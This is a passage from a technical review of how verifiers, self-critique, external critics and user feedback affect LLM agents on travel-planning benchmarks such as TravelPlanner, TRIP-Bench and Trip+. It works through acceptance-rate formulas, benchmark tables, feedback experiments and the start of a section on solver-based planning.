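If 200 of 1,000 drafts are valid (*p* = 0.2), a checker with *t* = 0.9 accepts 180 of them. If it also accepts 240 of the 800 invalid drafts (*f* = 0.3), only 180 of the 420 accepted drafts (43%) are valid. If it accepts only 40 invalid drafts (*f* = 0.05), the valid share rises to 82%. The share reaches 100% only when the checker is sound (*f* = 0).

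The number of drafts does not appear in this formula. More drafts make it likelier that the checker accepts something, but they do not make the accepted plan any better. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability that a system ends with a valid plan after at most *N* independent drafts:

$$S_N = \frac{pt}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = pt + (1-p)f$$

Here *s* is the chance that the checker accepts a given draft. With the same *p* and *t*, the formula gives these success rates:

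| False acceptance rate | 1 draft | 3 drafts | 10 drafts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0.3 | 18% | 34% | 43% | 43% |
| *f* = 0.05 | 18% | 43% | 75% | 82% |
| *f* = 0 | 18% | 45% | 86% | 100% |

A system limited to three drafts gains little from replacing a good checker with a perfect one. After ten drafts the difference is 11 points, and results with the lax checker have already stopped improving.

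Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same limit in programming, where a faulty program can pass a short set of tests. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the short set but failed a fuller one, so some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. When the researchers also penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero. A flawed itinerary similarly harms the traveller who books it, and a pass rate does not account for that harm.

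Useful comments change the calculation by raising *p*. In terms of odds, the checker multiplies a draft's odds of being valid by *t*/*f*:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{valid} \mid \text{accepted})}{\Pr(\text{invalid} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

If comments raise *p* from 0.2 to 0.5, the lax checker with *f* = 0.3 delivers valid plans 75% of the time instead of 43%. Good feedback, unlike repeated guessing, can therefore make up for some mistaken approvals.

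These calculations assume that every draft has the same chance of being valid and that neither drafts nor verdicts depend on earlier ones. Differences in difficulty between real requests lower the ceiling. If *p* is 0.4 for half the requests and zero for the rest, the average is still 0.2, but with *f* = 0.05 the ceiling falls from 82% to 46%, because the checker eventually approves a bad plan for every request the planner cannot solve. Stechly and colleagues' results show how strong this effect can be. GPT-4 solved 68% of Blocksworld problems with 15 guesses each, but it would have solved practically all of them if it had a 40% chance on every problem.

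Checkers also make the same mistakes as one another. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on a mathematics test fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote among such judges lowers the ceiling if it increases the ratio of false acceptances to correct ones. Voting lowered the ceiling on the mathematics test but not on a test of graduate-level science. Shared mistakes are especially likely when a model checks its own plan, because an error that looked right to the model during planning may look right again during checking.

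### Self-critique that checks every action

Later work at Google DeepMind had far better results with self-critique. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on planning puzzles, with 16 worked examples in the planning prompt and up to ten rounds of critique. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. In the first and last rows, the self-critique figure is based on a vote among five critiques of each plan.

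| Puzzle | One draft | Self-critique | VAL's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 37.8 | 37.3 |

The critique prompt states the rules of the puzzle and sets out three steps for every action: look up its conditions, verify that they hold, then apply the action and write down the new state. This is close to what VAL does. Bohnet and colleagues gradually removed these instructions in tests on 1,000 Blocksworld problems. The first drafts solved about 56% of the problems.

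| Critique prompt | Solved after ten rounds | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and three-step procedure | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| Without the rules | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| Also without the three steps | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| Also without the instruction to verify each action | 57.5% | 3,400 |

With the vaguest prompt, almost the whole gain disappeared, apparently because the checker approved bad plans early. Each round takes one call to plan and one to check, so 3,400 calls amount to only 1.7 rounds per problem, even though nearly half the first drafts were wrong. False acceptances were still the most common error with the better prompts, while false rejections were very rare.

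Voting helped here, unlike in Iyengar's mathematics example. With a prompt that included worked critiques, voting over five critiques per plan raised the score from 79.7% to 84.6%, so some of the checker's mistakes must have varied between calls.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved by about 21 points each on the smaller Blocksworld problems, but the smaller Gemma 2-27B did not improve on Blocksworld. All these models date from 2024 and do not produce long reasoning before they answer. The prompts and models differ from those in the earlier GPT-4 experiments, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The stepwise removal is better evidence because it used the same model and problems throughout.

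### LLM-Modulo: the benchmark's rules as critics

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) sets out LLM-Modulo, the Arizona State group's answer to unreliable self-critique. A language model proposes plans, and external critics test them and send back any problems they find. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) applied this design to TravelPlanner in sole-planning mode. They turned the benchmark's own constraint tests into critics written in code. A format critic first checks that the other critics can read the plan. The system then combines all the problems into one prompt, for up to ten rounds.

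The follow-up paper, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), includes an example for the Washington to Myrtle Beach trip. GPT-4o-mini chose a lodging called "Cozy Brooklyn Room". The critics reported that this choice broke the minimum-stay rule and that the breakfast on day 3 was invalid or absent from the data, and the model had to return a corrected plan.

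The two papers report these final pass rates on the 180 validation requests:

| Base model | One draft | LLM-Modulo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 25.0% |

Because the critics apply the same rules as the scoring program, they never accept a plan that the benchmark would reject. The highest possible score is therefore 100%, and every failure is a request for which the model found no acceptable plan in ten rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on three requests in four. The system can identify failed plans and withhold them. A real travel service would not have the scoring rules, so its critics could guarantee only that a plan followed the rules somebody had written down.

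GPT-3.5-Turbo produced nine valid plans with all the critics, five with only the commonsense critics, three with only the hard-constraint critics and two with only the format critic. These numbers are too small to rank the groups with confidence. For both GPT models in the first paper, the critics that flagged problems most often were those for cost, lodging and invalid information in the itinerary.

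Neither paper tests blind guessing on TravelPlanner, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from the checker's objections. The second paper's models ran at temperature 0, where a model tends to give the same answer to the same prompt. Blind repetition would have achieved little there, so the objections probably helped at least by getting the model to write something new. On a meeting-scheduling task, GPT-4o-mini did consistently worse when it was told only that its proposed time did not work. The first objection alone helped about as much as the full list, much as in Blocksworld. Asking for several candidate schedules in each round raised the score from 61.6% to 87.4%, which again shows that more attempts help when the checker is sound.

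Another variant deleted lodgings from the prompt once a critic had rejected them, and GPT-4o's valid plans rose from 38 to 65. The critics had already objected to those lodgings in words, so removing an unsuitable option evidently helped more than telling the model it was unsuitable. The comparison run had five fewer valid plans than the same system in the main results, so results probably vary somewhat between runs, but the gain of 27 plans is much larger than that difference.

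### Rules, random comments and model critics

Chen and colleagues, whose experiments with shortened travel data appear above, ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison on TravelPlanner. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the first plans, and GPT-4-Turbo revised them for four rounds. Chen and colleagues varied only the source of feedback on the commonsense constraints: the benchmark's rules, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, or a generator of random comments in the right format.

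| Source of feedback | Final pass rate before | After round 1 | After round 4 | Plans improved in round 1 | Plans made worse in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's rules | 7.2% | 11.7% | 13.9% | 46.1% | 1.1% |
| Random comments | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 21.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7.2% | 8.9% | 7.8% | 22.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 7.2% | 9.4% | 6.7% | 34.4% | 25.0% |

The random comments control for the effect of another attempt. About a fifth of the plans got better after these comments, but slightly more got worse. GPT-4-Turbo's comments improved more plans than the random ones did, so they carried some information. But GPT-4-Turbo also criticised plans that were already valid, and the reviser then made them worse. The rules avoided most of that harm, at least in the first round.

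Accurate feedback mainly helped plans meet commonsense constraints. Over four rounds, the share of plans that met every commonsense constraint rose from 32.2% to 59.4%, while the share that met every hard constraint rose only from 17.8% to 21.7%. The feedback never mentioned budgets or room types, so a revision that fixed a repeated restaurant would not necessarily make the plan cheaper.

Chen and colleagues also put feedback into training. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the benchmark's 45 example plans. Feedback-aware fine-tuning adds faulty plans, each with the rule checker's verdict on every constraint, which brings the training data to 14,800 samples. The model learns to write the plan that goes with a given set of verdicts. For a new request, the prompt marks every verdict as "success", which steers the model toward the kind of plan that passed.

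Llama 3-8B produced fully valid plans for none of the 180 requests before training, 7 (3.9%) after ordinary fine-tuning and 15 (8.3%) after feedback-aware fine-tuning. The share of individual hard constraints met rose more clearly, from 7.9% to 12.4% and then to 36.9%. However, feedback-aware fine-tuning used over 300 times as many samples, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the verdicts from that of more data.

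### Correct feedback that models do not use

Models still fail to solve many problems even when a sound verifier gives them clear comments. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the cause was the comments or how the models used them. They gave models nine sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and often a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The models could try each question up to ten times.

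Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, which reasons at length before answering, started higher than the other models on several tests but also levelled off below its target, the score it would have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the best models stayed 15 to 25% below their targets. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the remaining errors of the two Claude 3.7 versions on four of the tests. In 63% to 100% of these errors, the feedback was clear and correct but the model failed to apply it. Human labels agreed with o4-mini's on 96% of a sample. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to an option they had already learned was wrong.

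Detailed comments raised Llama 4 Maverick's AIME score to 73.3%, 26.7 points higher than with bare "wrong" verdicts. More random sampling made little difference. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already tried worked better, but did not close the gap. LLM-Modulo similarly deletes rejected lodgings. In both cases, software rules out known mistakes instead of relying on the model to avoid them. The researchers have not established why models ignore feedback. They found no link with the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps.

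*Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) reports that, in plan repair, specific external error reports only occasionally fixed a nearly correct plan. Outside planning, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions written with and without a user's comment. The comment raised the share of real-world issues fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Large models may therefore gain less from comments, since they find more of the faults without help. These percentages may not carry over to planning tasks.

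### Why some language-model checkers help

ATLAS contradicts the early studies less than it seems to. Three rounds with a language-model checker raised its final pass rate from 17.8% to 31.1%, even without further searches, but GPT-4's self-critique also raised its Blocksworld score, from 40% to 55%. Both gains roughly doubled the odds of success. With no limit on drafts, a filter that accepted valid drafts twice as often as invalid ones would produce about the same gain, even if its comments were useless. A mediocre checker can therefore improve a weak planner and still be far less effective than a sound checker.

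One possible reason GPT-4-Turbo's critiques brought no lasting gain on TravelPlanner itself is that, unlike ATLAS, the critic had no explicit list of constraints written for each request. Bohnet and colleagues' results support this explanation, as does *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), in which a planner writes specific tests for each sub-task. These tests generally let through fewer faulty results than generic model checks, though they sometimes rejected correct work. A list alone cannot be enough, because Chen and colleagues' critic had a description of all eight commonsense constraints. That description was the same for every trip, whereas ATLAS's list might state that a particular lodging must accept a two-night stay.

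Access to retrieved data does not explain the difference here, since GPT-4-Turbo also had the travel data, but it can affect how well a checker works. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) tests a checker for research agents with and without the ability to consult sources. Without it, the checker caught obvious failures but accepted many answers based on invented facts. A travel checker without access to the search results would have the same trouble detecting an invented restaurant.

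Travel constraints may also be easier to check than puzzles. A checker can find a repeated restaurant by comparing a few names, but it has to track every block after every move to check a Blocksworld plan. However, graph colouring also needs only simple comparisons, and GPT-4 rejected nearly all the valid colourings. The size of each question put to the model may matter more than the difficulty of the task. When the research checker could consult sources but did not break its work into small questions, it tended to redo the whole task and repeat the original agent's errors.

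ATLAS also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger base model than GPT-4-Turbo. No experiment described here keeps the model fixed while changing the list, the data and the form of the checks one at a time. Running ATLAS with TravelPlanner's scoring program in place of its own checker, once with full comments and once with only a verdict, would show how much false approvals hurt its plans and how much the comments help the planner.

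## Multi-turn experiments: added requirements and corrective feedback

In multi-turn experiments, the user replies to a finished plan and the agent has to revise it, whereas a check round takes place inside the agent before the user sees a plan. Researchers use the term "multi-turn" for two designs. In one, the user adds a requirement each turn, such as a budget or a room type, which makes the task harder and may invalidate a plan that was valid. In the other, the requirements stay the same and the user reports what is wrong with the plan. A score after three turns therefore measures something different in each design.

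### Requirements added one at a time

*Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) tested two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B, on 120 TravelPlanner requests that had a budget and one to three local constraints. The models received either every requirement in one message or all but one or two, which were added in later turns. All versions of a request ended with the same requirements, so the final plans are comparable. The models had all the travel data in advance and saw the whole conversation at every turn.

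The table gives the percentage of constraints that the plans met.

| Order of requirements | GPT-4o, local | GPT-4o, budget | Llama, local | Llama, budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one message | 66 | 52 | 57 | 44 |
| Two turns, budget last | 62 | 63 | 62 | 67 |
| Two turns, local constraint last | 62 | 47 | 63 | 45 |
| Three turns, local constraint then budget | 65 | 62 | 63 | 56 |
| Three turns, budget then local constraint | 65 | 54 | 61 | 52 |

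Order hardly affected compliance with the local constraints, but both models kept to the budget more often when it came last. (The paper's text gives Llama's lower two-turn figure as 52%, not 45%.) Oh and colleagues conclude that models struggle to stay within a budget as further requirements arrive, but the single-message results suggest that the later local constraints did little additional harm. Budget compliance was about as low with a single message as when the budget came first. Putting the budget last helped considerably, possibly because the model then had a complete plan to price and only one thing to change. With three turns, this advantage shrank to 8 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Llama.

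Plans that had met the budget often exceeded it after the user added a local constraint, and the reverse was less common. Some of this decline in budget compliance is unavoidable, because a request for an entire home can raise the cost of the cheapest valid plan but never lower it. The agent also has to recalculate the cost of the whole trip after changing the room.

In another 134 scenarios, the second message contained a preference that conflicted with the budget. The user might ask for a certain cuisine several times "if possible", when the budget was too low to cover both that and the other requirements. The agent should have put the budget first, but GPT-4o exceeded it in 59% of cases and Llama in 61.9%.

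Oh and colleagues interpret this as a failure to rank requirements by importance. However, the same models exceeded the budget in 53% and 55% of the two-turn trips that ended with an ordinary local constraint, where a plan could satisfy every requirement. The preference may therefore have caused only a small part of the violations. The two sets of requests differ, so a firmer estimate would require running the same 134 scenarios without the preference.

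### ATLAS with added requirements

Choi and colleagues built similar variants for agents that had to search for their own information. When a new requirement arrives, ATLAS keeps the options it has already found, and its constraint manager writes a new list of constraints. It searches again only if it cannot make a valid plan from the saved options. The baseline, ReAct, had no check rounds or further searches. Global requirements in this test were the budget and the number of travellers.

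| Requirements added | Tests | ReAct, final pass rate | ATLAS, final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One local | 189 | 30.16% | 39.15% |
| One global | 240 | 26.25% | 39.59% |
| Local, then global | 378 | 15.34% | 33.60% |
| Global, then local | 378 | 17.20% | 31.75% |

When the same requirements were spread over three turns instead of two, the number of valid plans fell by almost half for ReAct but by less than a fifth for ATLAS. The final requirements were the same, so a harder trip can't explain the drop. ReAct may have been planning from searches made before the user's later requests, a problem ATLAS could correct by searching again.

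The order of the requirements made little difference. ReAct produced seven more valid plans when the global requirement came first, and ATLAS produced seven more when it came last. However, an effect on budgets alone could be hard to see in the final pass rate. The 378 tests also reuse the same 120 requests in different combinations, so they provide less evidence than 378 independent tests would.

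A score for the last plan alone doesn't show whether the last requirement broke a good plan or the plan was faulty from the start. Bui and colleagues also report only this score for HiMAP-Travel on these variants.

### TRIP-Bench: conversations of up to 15 turns

Besides adding requirements, real users change their minds, withdraw requests and ask to go back to an earlier version. *TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulates nine such behaviours, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user. Its database covers 40 cities, over 80,000 hotels and over 400,000 restaurants, and agents have 18 tools for searching it. The longest conversations have 15 user turns and over 150 tool calls.

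The easy and medium tasks mostly involve added, changed or withdrawn requirements. There are also four sets of hard tasks:

- Long conversations, in which the user reveals requirements in small steps.
- Impossible requests, which the user later withdraws.
- Ambiguous requests, which the user clarifies only if the agent asks or makes a mistake.
- Two similar itineraries, which the user switches between or asks the agent to merge.

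Under the strict score, a plan must satisfy every user requirement and 12 general rules. The loose score requires a complete plan with real places, but allows one broken user requirement and two faults in areas such as timing, route or variety. The table shows the percentage of tasks that models solved with extended reasoning. All columns except the last use the strict score.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Long | Impossible | Ambiguous | Two itineraries | All, strict | All, loose |
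|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49 | 13 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 18.5 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10.5 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8.5 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 23.3 |

No model fully solved any task with impossible or ambiguous requests. GPT-5.2 relied heavily on extended reasoning and solved only 0.5% of all tasks without it. The gap between the strict and loose scores indicates that many final plans had only a few faults. Scores fell from easy to hard tasks, but the harder tasks also had more requirements and longer trips, so the decline does not measure the effect of conversation alone.

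### Training a model on each turn

Shen and colleagues also trained smaller models for these conversations. They first ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on about 120,000 synthetic tasks, which produced only about 500 fully correct transcripts. They then kept the tool results and gave the model error reports for three rounds of repair, which produced about 9,000 correct transcripts. Three more attempts at the original success rate would have added only about 1,500, so the error reports probably helped a lot. But the repairs were easier than new attempts because they started from finished searches. Further filtering left about 3,000 transcripts for the smaller models to imitate.

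The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each conversation several times and the training strengthens the better attempts. The researchers call their method GTPO. At turn *t*, the basic reward is the share of constraints that the plan meets, or zero if the plan is not feasible:

$$r_t = F_t \cdot \frac{1}{|I_t|} \sum_{i \in I_t} c_{t,i}$$

*F<sub>t</sub>* is 1 for a feasible plan and 0 otherwise, *I<sub>t</sub>* is the set of constraints that apply at that turn, and *c<sub>t,i</sub>* is 1 if the plan meets constraint *i*. GTPO changes this reward in three steps:

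1. It standardises each constraint's scores across the turns of a conversation. A constraint that the agent meets on every turn, or on none, then contributes nothing.
2. It subtracts the previous turn's reward, so that $d_t = r_t - r_{t-1}$. If the previous plan was not feasible, it subtracts the best reward that any attempt earned at that turn, so an agent gains nothing by failing first and recovering later.
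3. It standardises *d<sub>t</sub>* across the attempts at the same turn.

The subtraction makes the reward depend on how much a revision improves the plan. Suppose a plan meets nine of ten constraints at turn 2 and eight of ten at turn 3. Ignoring standardisation, turn 3 would earn a reward of 0.8 without the subtraction, mostly for good choices made earlier. With the subtraction, it earns −0.1 because the revision made the plan worse.

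Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, solved no tasks before training. After the imitation stage, it solved 3% of easy tasks under the strict score and 32% under the loose one. GTPO raised these figures to 21% and 49%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with extended reasoning (11% and 42%). The trained model solved 5% of medium tasks under the strict score. The hard tasks were too long for its context window.

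These results show the benefit of training on the benchmark's own rules more clearly than the benefit of each step. With a smaller model, adding the subtraction raised the easy scores by 3 points (strict) and 1 point (loose) but lowered the loose medium score by 2. The scores are consistent with about 100 tasks at each of these levels, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### Trip+: new requests and earlier commitments

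*Trip+*, from June 2026, gives each revised plan two separate scores. Request fulfilment measures whether the plan incorporates the latest change, and intent preservation measures whether it still satisfies everything that applied before. The benchmark has 153 conversations with 570 user turns, set in 40 Chinese cities. Agents have 11 tools and a profile of the traveller, and they must write an itinerary accurate to the minute. At each turn, the agent must also decide whether to plan, ask for clarification or report that no solution exists.

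The table shows six of the 18 models. The last column covers only turns on which the agent correctly chose to plan.

| Model | Correct type of response | Request fulfilment | Intent preservation | Hard constraints in plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.4% | 73.8% | 77.0% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.4% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 87.0% | 72.1% | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.1% | 66.6% | 71.4% | 83.8% |
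| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 55.9% | 54.9% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 33.7% | 20.3% | 10.3% | 72.4% |

A model can score low on preservation without having lost earlier information. When Qwen3.5-122B planned, it met hard constraints almost as often as Gemma, but it gave the wrong type of response on two-thirds of turns. The middle columns cover all interactions, so they probably count most of these turns as failures.

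Gemini 3.1 Pro's results by turn are better evidence that revision itself is difficult. When the weather changed or an attraction closed, it chose the right type of response 90% of the time, but request fulfilment fell to 60%. When the user's needs kept changing, intent preservation fell to 71% by the fourth turn. Fulfilment was lowest, at 41%, after an ambiguous third message in a long conversation. The messages are synthetic and state each change clearly except where they are deliberately ambiguous, so vaguer messages from real users could cause more errors.

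### Corrective feedback with live search

The largest gains from feedback come from the second design, in which a message reports specific faults. Choi and colleagues tested ATLAS on TravelPlanner's validation requests, replacing the sandbox with Google searches and moving the travel dates to the weeks after the experiment, which ran in August 2025. ATLAS could use up to three rounds of checking after each search and up to five further searches per turn. The researchers compared ATLAS with ReAct and with a single agent that did not divide the work between roles.

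After each faulty plan, the agent received its original request, the plan and a list of violations. One traveller wanted a week in three Californian cities, starting from Kona in Hawaii. The first plan combined flights with driving and used one San Francisco restaurant twice. The feedback identified both problems and explained the rules they broke. It also listed one invalid restaurant and one hallucinated lodging. ATLAS's constraint manager turned these comments into constraints, including bans on that restaurant and lodging. The search advisor then requested flights between the Californian cities, and the new plan used them.

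The no-hallucination rate is the share of plans in which every detail came from the search results and was accurate. A language model with its own search tool judged accuracy. The other columns give the final pass rate and, for each type of constraint, the percentage of plans that met all constraints of that type.

| Agent | Feedback turns | Commonsense | Hard | No hallucination | Final pass rate |
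|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 65.0 | 3.9 |
| | 1 | 18.3 | 22.8 | 62.2 | 17.2 |
| | 2 | 31.1 | 27.8 | 65.6 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 0 | 21.7 | 51.7 | 76.2 | 21.1 |
| | 1 | 52.2 | 62.8 | 74.4 | 51.7 |
| | 2 | 58.9 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 58.9 |
| ATLAS | 0 | 26.1 | 62.8 | 76.1 | 26.1 |
| | 1 | 70.0 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 69.4 |
| | 2 | 83.9 | 86.1 | 92.2 | 83.9 |

For ReAct and ATLAS, the final pass rate was almost identical to the commonsense rate at every turn. Nearly every plan that met all the commonsense constraints also met the hard ones, so most of the improvement came from fixing commonsense violations.

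ATLAS also kept improving for longer. The first feedback turn cut its failing plans by 59%, and the second cut the remaining ones by 47%. For ReAct, the reductions were 39% and 15%. ReAct's slowdown resembles the plateaus that Jiang and colleagues observed on question-answering tests, where even the best models levelled off 3–8% below their target on graduate-level science questions.

### Why ReAct kept inventing facts

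Choi and colleagues found that all three agents easily corrected plans that repeated a restaurant. An agent can fix this by choosing another name from its list, and live search supplied plenty of names. An invented hotel is harder to fix because the feedback identifies it as false but doesn't supply a real replacement. If the agent doesn't look one up, it may invent another hotel.

The checker alone cannot explain why ATLAS did better. Before any feedback, ATLAS invented details as often as ReAct, even though its checker had already compared every plan with the search results. In live search, the results can be false, because a language model extracts them from web pages and may add details. A checker that relies on those results will accept an invented hotel if the search agent has listed it.

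The feedback therefore gave ATLAS information that its checker lacked. Once the constraint manager had recorded that a hotel must not appear, the checker could reject any draft that used it, and the search advisor could look for alternatives. ReAct received the same kind of message but had no separate step to enforce it. This explanation fits both the equal starting rates and the later difference, but Choi and colleagues did not test it by removing components in the live setting.

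ReAct may also have copied items from the old plan, which was part of its new input. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measures a similar effect in small models that call tools. Recording a failed call and its error message made all six models more likely to write that call again. They repeated it word for word on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the text, whatever the error message was. A much larger model may be less prone to this. ReAct's flat rate of about 76% fits both explanations, since it does not distinguish old inventions that survived from new ones that replaced them.

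### How much of the gain comes from the feedback

The live experiment had no condition in which agents retried without feedback. Iyengar's formula for repeated drafts gives a rough upper limit on what such retries could achieve. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, three independent attempts, each with the first-turn success rate *p*, would solve a share $1 - (1-p)^3$ of the requests.

| Agent | First attempt | Three independent attempts | Two feedback turns |
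|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3.9% | 11% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 21.1% | 51% | 58.9% |
| ATLAS | 26.1% | 60% | 83.9% |

Real requests differ in difficulty, which would lower the figures in the middle column, so retries could explain up to 30 of ReAct's 38 points of improvement and up to 34 of ATLAS's 58. The rest of ATLAS's gain probably comes from the feedback, although ATLAS also keeps its search results between turns, which could help a second attempt even without comments. The evaluator's verdict also helps, as the experiments with repeated guessing and a sound verifier showed. A real traveller who cannot tell that a plan is faulty would not ask for another.

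Experiments on other tasks isolate the effect of feedback more cleanly. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts, either independently or with feedback after each failure. On one set of specialist reasoning tasks, independent attempts solved at most about 14%, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% with feedback. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) compared specific comments with a bare instruction to try again when models translated ordinary sentences into formal statements about timing. The comments raised accuracy by 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points in four models.

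For travel, the closest controlled comparison is a TRIP-Bench experiment by Shen and colleagues. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2 all the requirements at once, spread them over several turns, or did the latter with a simulated user who also reported errors. The table shows the percentage of tasks the model solved.

| Condition | Easy, strict | Medium, strict | Easy, loose | Medium, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
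| All requirements at once | 27 | 10 | 79 | 53 |
| Several turns, no error reports | 12 | 4 | 68 | 32 |
| Several turns, with error reports | 31 | 9 | 71 | 41 |

Without error reports, spreading the requirements over several turns roughly halved the strict scores, and error reports restored them. On easy tasks, the reports raised the strict score by 19 points but the loose score by only 3, which suggests that they mainly helped the model fix the last few faults in nearly correct plans. The reports also gave the model extra chances to revise, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of their content from the effect of the extra attempts. The hard tasks are less informative, because some of their scores without error reports are impossible with 50 tasks per set, the number that the main results imply.

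Choi and colleagues' feedback was also unusually helpful because it listed the violations counted in the final score. Yen and colleagues found that models tended to repair far more faults when the comments were written with access to the grading criteria. They also found that a revision could address every comment and still fail because it introduced an error into something that had been correct.

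Some of the feedback gave ATLAS rules that few travellers would state, such as the ban on combining flights with driving. A user who complained only about what mattered to them might never mention this rule or the ban on repeated restaurants. When Choi and colleagues gave the constraint manager both rules in advance, ATLAS's final pass rate in the sandbox rose from 44.4% to 59.4% without any feedback turns.

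The factuality scores are uncertain as well. The judge used the same base model as the agents, so it may have accepted plausible details that the agents had invented. If the judge also supplied the reports of hallucinated items, ATLAS revised its plans using feedback from the same judge that later scored them. However, ReAct had the same number of turns and its factuality did not improve, so a lenient judge and repeated attempts cannot alone explain why ATLAS's did.

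### Why 84% is not comparable with the sandbox score

ATLAS's final pass rate was 83.9% with live search, almost twice its 44.4% in the sandbox, but the two tests differ in more than the feedback. Choi and colleagues dropped room types and house rules from the live test because web searches rarely return them. The live hotel records also lacked a field for minimum stay, a constraint that caused many failures in the sandbox. Live search offered many more hotels and restaurants, whereas a sandbox request may have very few valid solutions.

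Budgets were less certain in the live test. The instructions for restaurant searches required the model to estimate an average price when it found none, using clues such as dollar signs and the local cost of living. The instructions for flight searches required it to fill in every field and allowed an airline code in place of a flight number. A plan could therefore meet its budget using estimated prices, and its flight might not be specific enough to book.

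The closest comparison is between the first plans, before any feedback. ATLAS passed 26.1% of live requests and 44.4% of sandbox requests, while ReAct scored about 21% in both. Choi and colleagues suggest that live search offers so many options that a first valid plan is easier to find, which reduces the need for ATLAS's extra components. That could explain why ATLAS's lead over ReAct was smaller with live search, but not why ATLAS did worse there despite having fewer constraints to meet. Its commonsense rate fell from 48.3% in the sandbox to 26.1% live, so any benefit from the extra options did not make up for the new errors.

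## Systems that enforce constraints with solvers and program code

The agents described so far mostly let a language model choose the flights and hotels, then check its choices for broken rules. Another approach leaves the choosing to ordinary software. The language model translates the request into a form the software can process, and the software either searches for a plan that satisfies every rule or blocks choices that break one. Zhao, Feng and Li call these two approaches "LLM as Planner" and "LLM as Translator" in *AgentTravel*, though several recent systems combine them.

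### From a request to a set of formulas

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, built a translator for TravelPlanner. It handles a request in four steps:

1. A language model turns the request into instructions in ordinary language on nine topics, from destination cities to the budget.
2. The model turns each instruction into Python code, guided by handwritten examples based on three training requests.
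3. The code searches the database and passes the options and constraints to Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. Such a solver looks for values that make a set of logical and arithmetic statements true.
4. The model turns the solver's answer into a readable itinerary.

One request is for three people to travel from Atlanta to two cities in Minnesota over five days for at most $7,900. A trip to *k* cities has *k* + 1 journeys. Let *t<sub>i</sub>* be the day of journey *i*, counting from 0. The first journey must take place on the first day, the last on the last day and the other in between:

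$$t_0 = 0, \qquad t_2 = 4, \qquad t_0 < t_1 < t_2$$

If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the lodging in city *i* and *m*(*a<sub>i</sub>*) its minimum stay, the minimum-stay constraint is

$$m(a_i) \le t_i - t_{i-1} \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, k$$

The budget constraint, slightly simplified, is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} f_i + n \sum_{j} q_j + \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i \, p(a_i)\,(t_i - t_{i-1}) \le B$$

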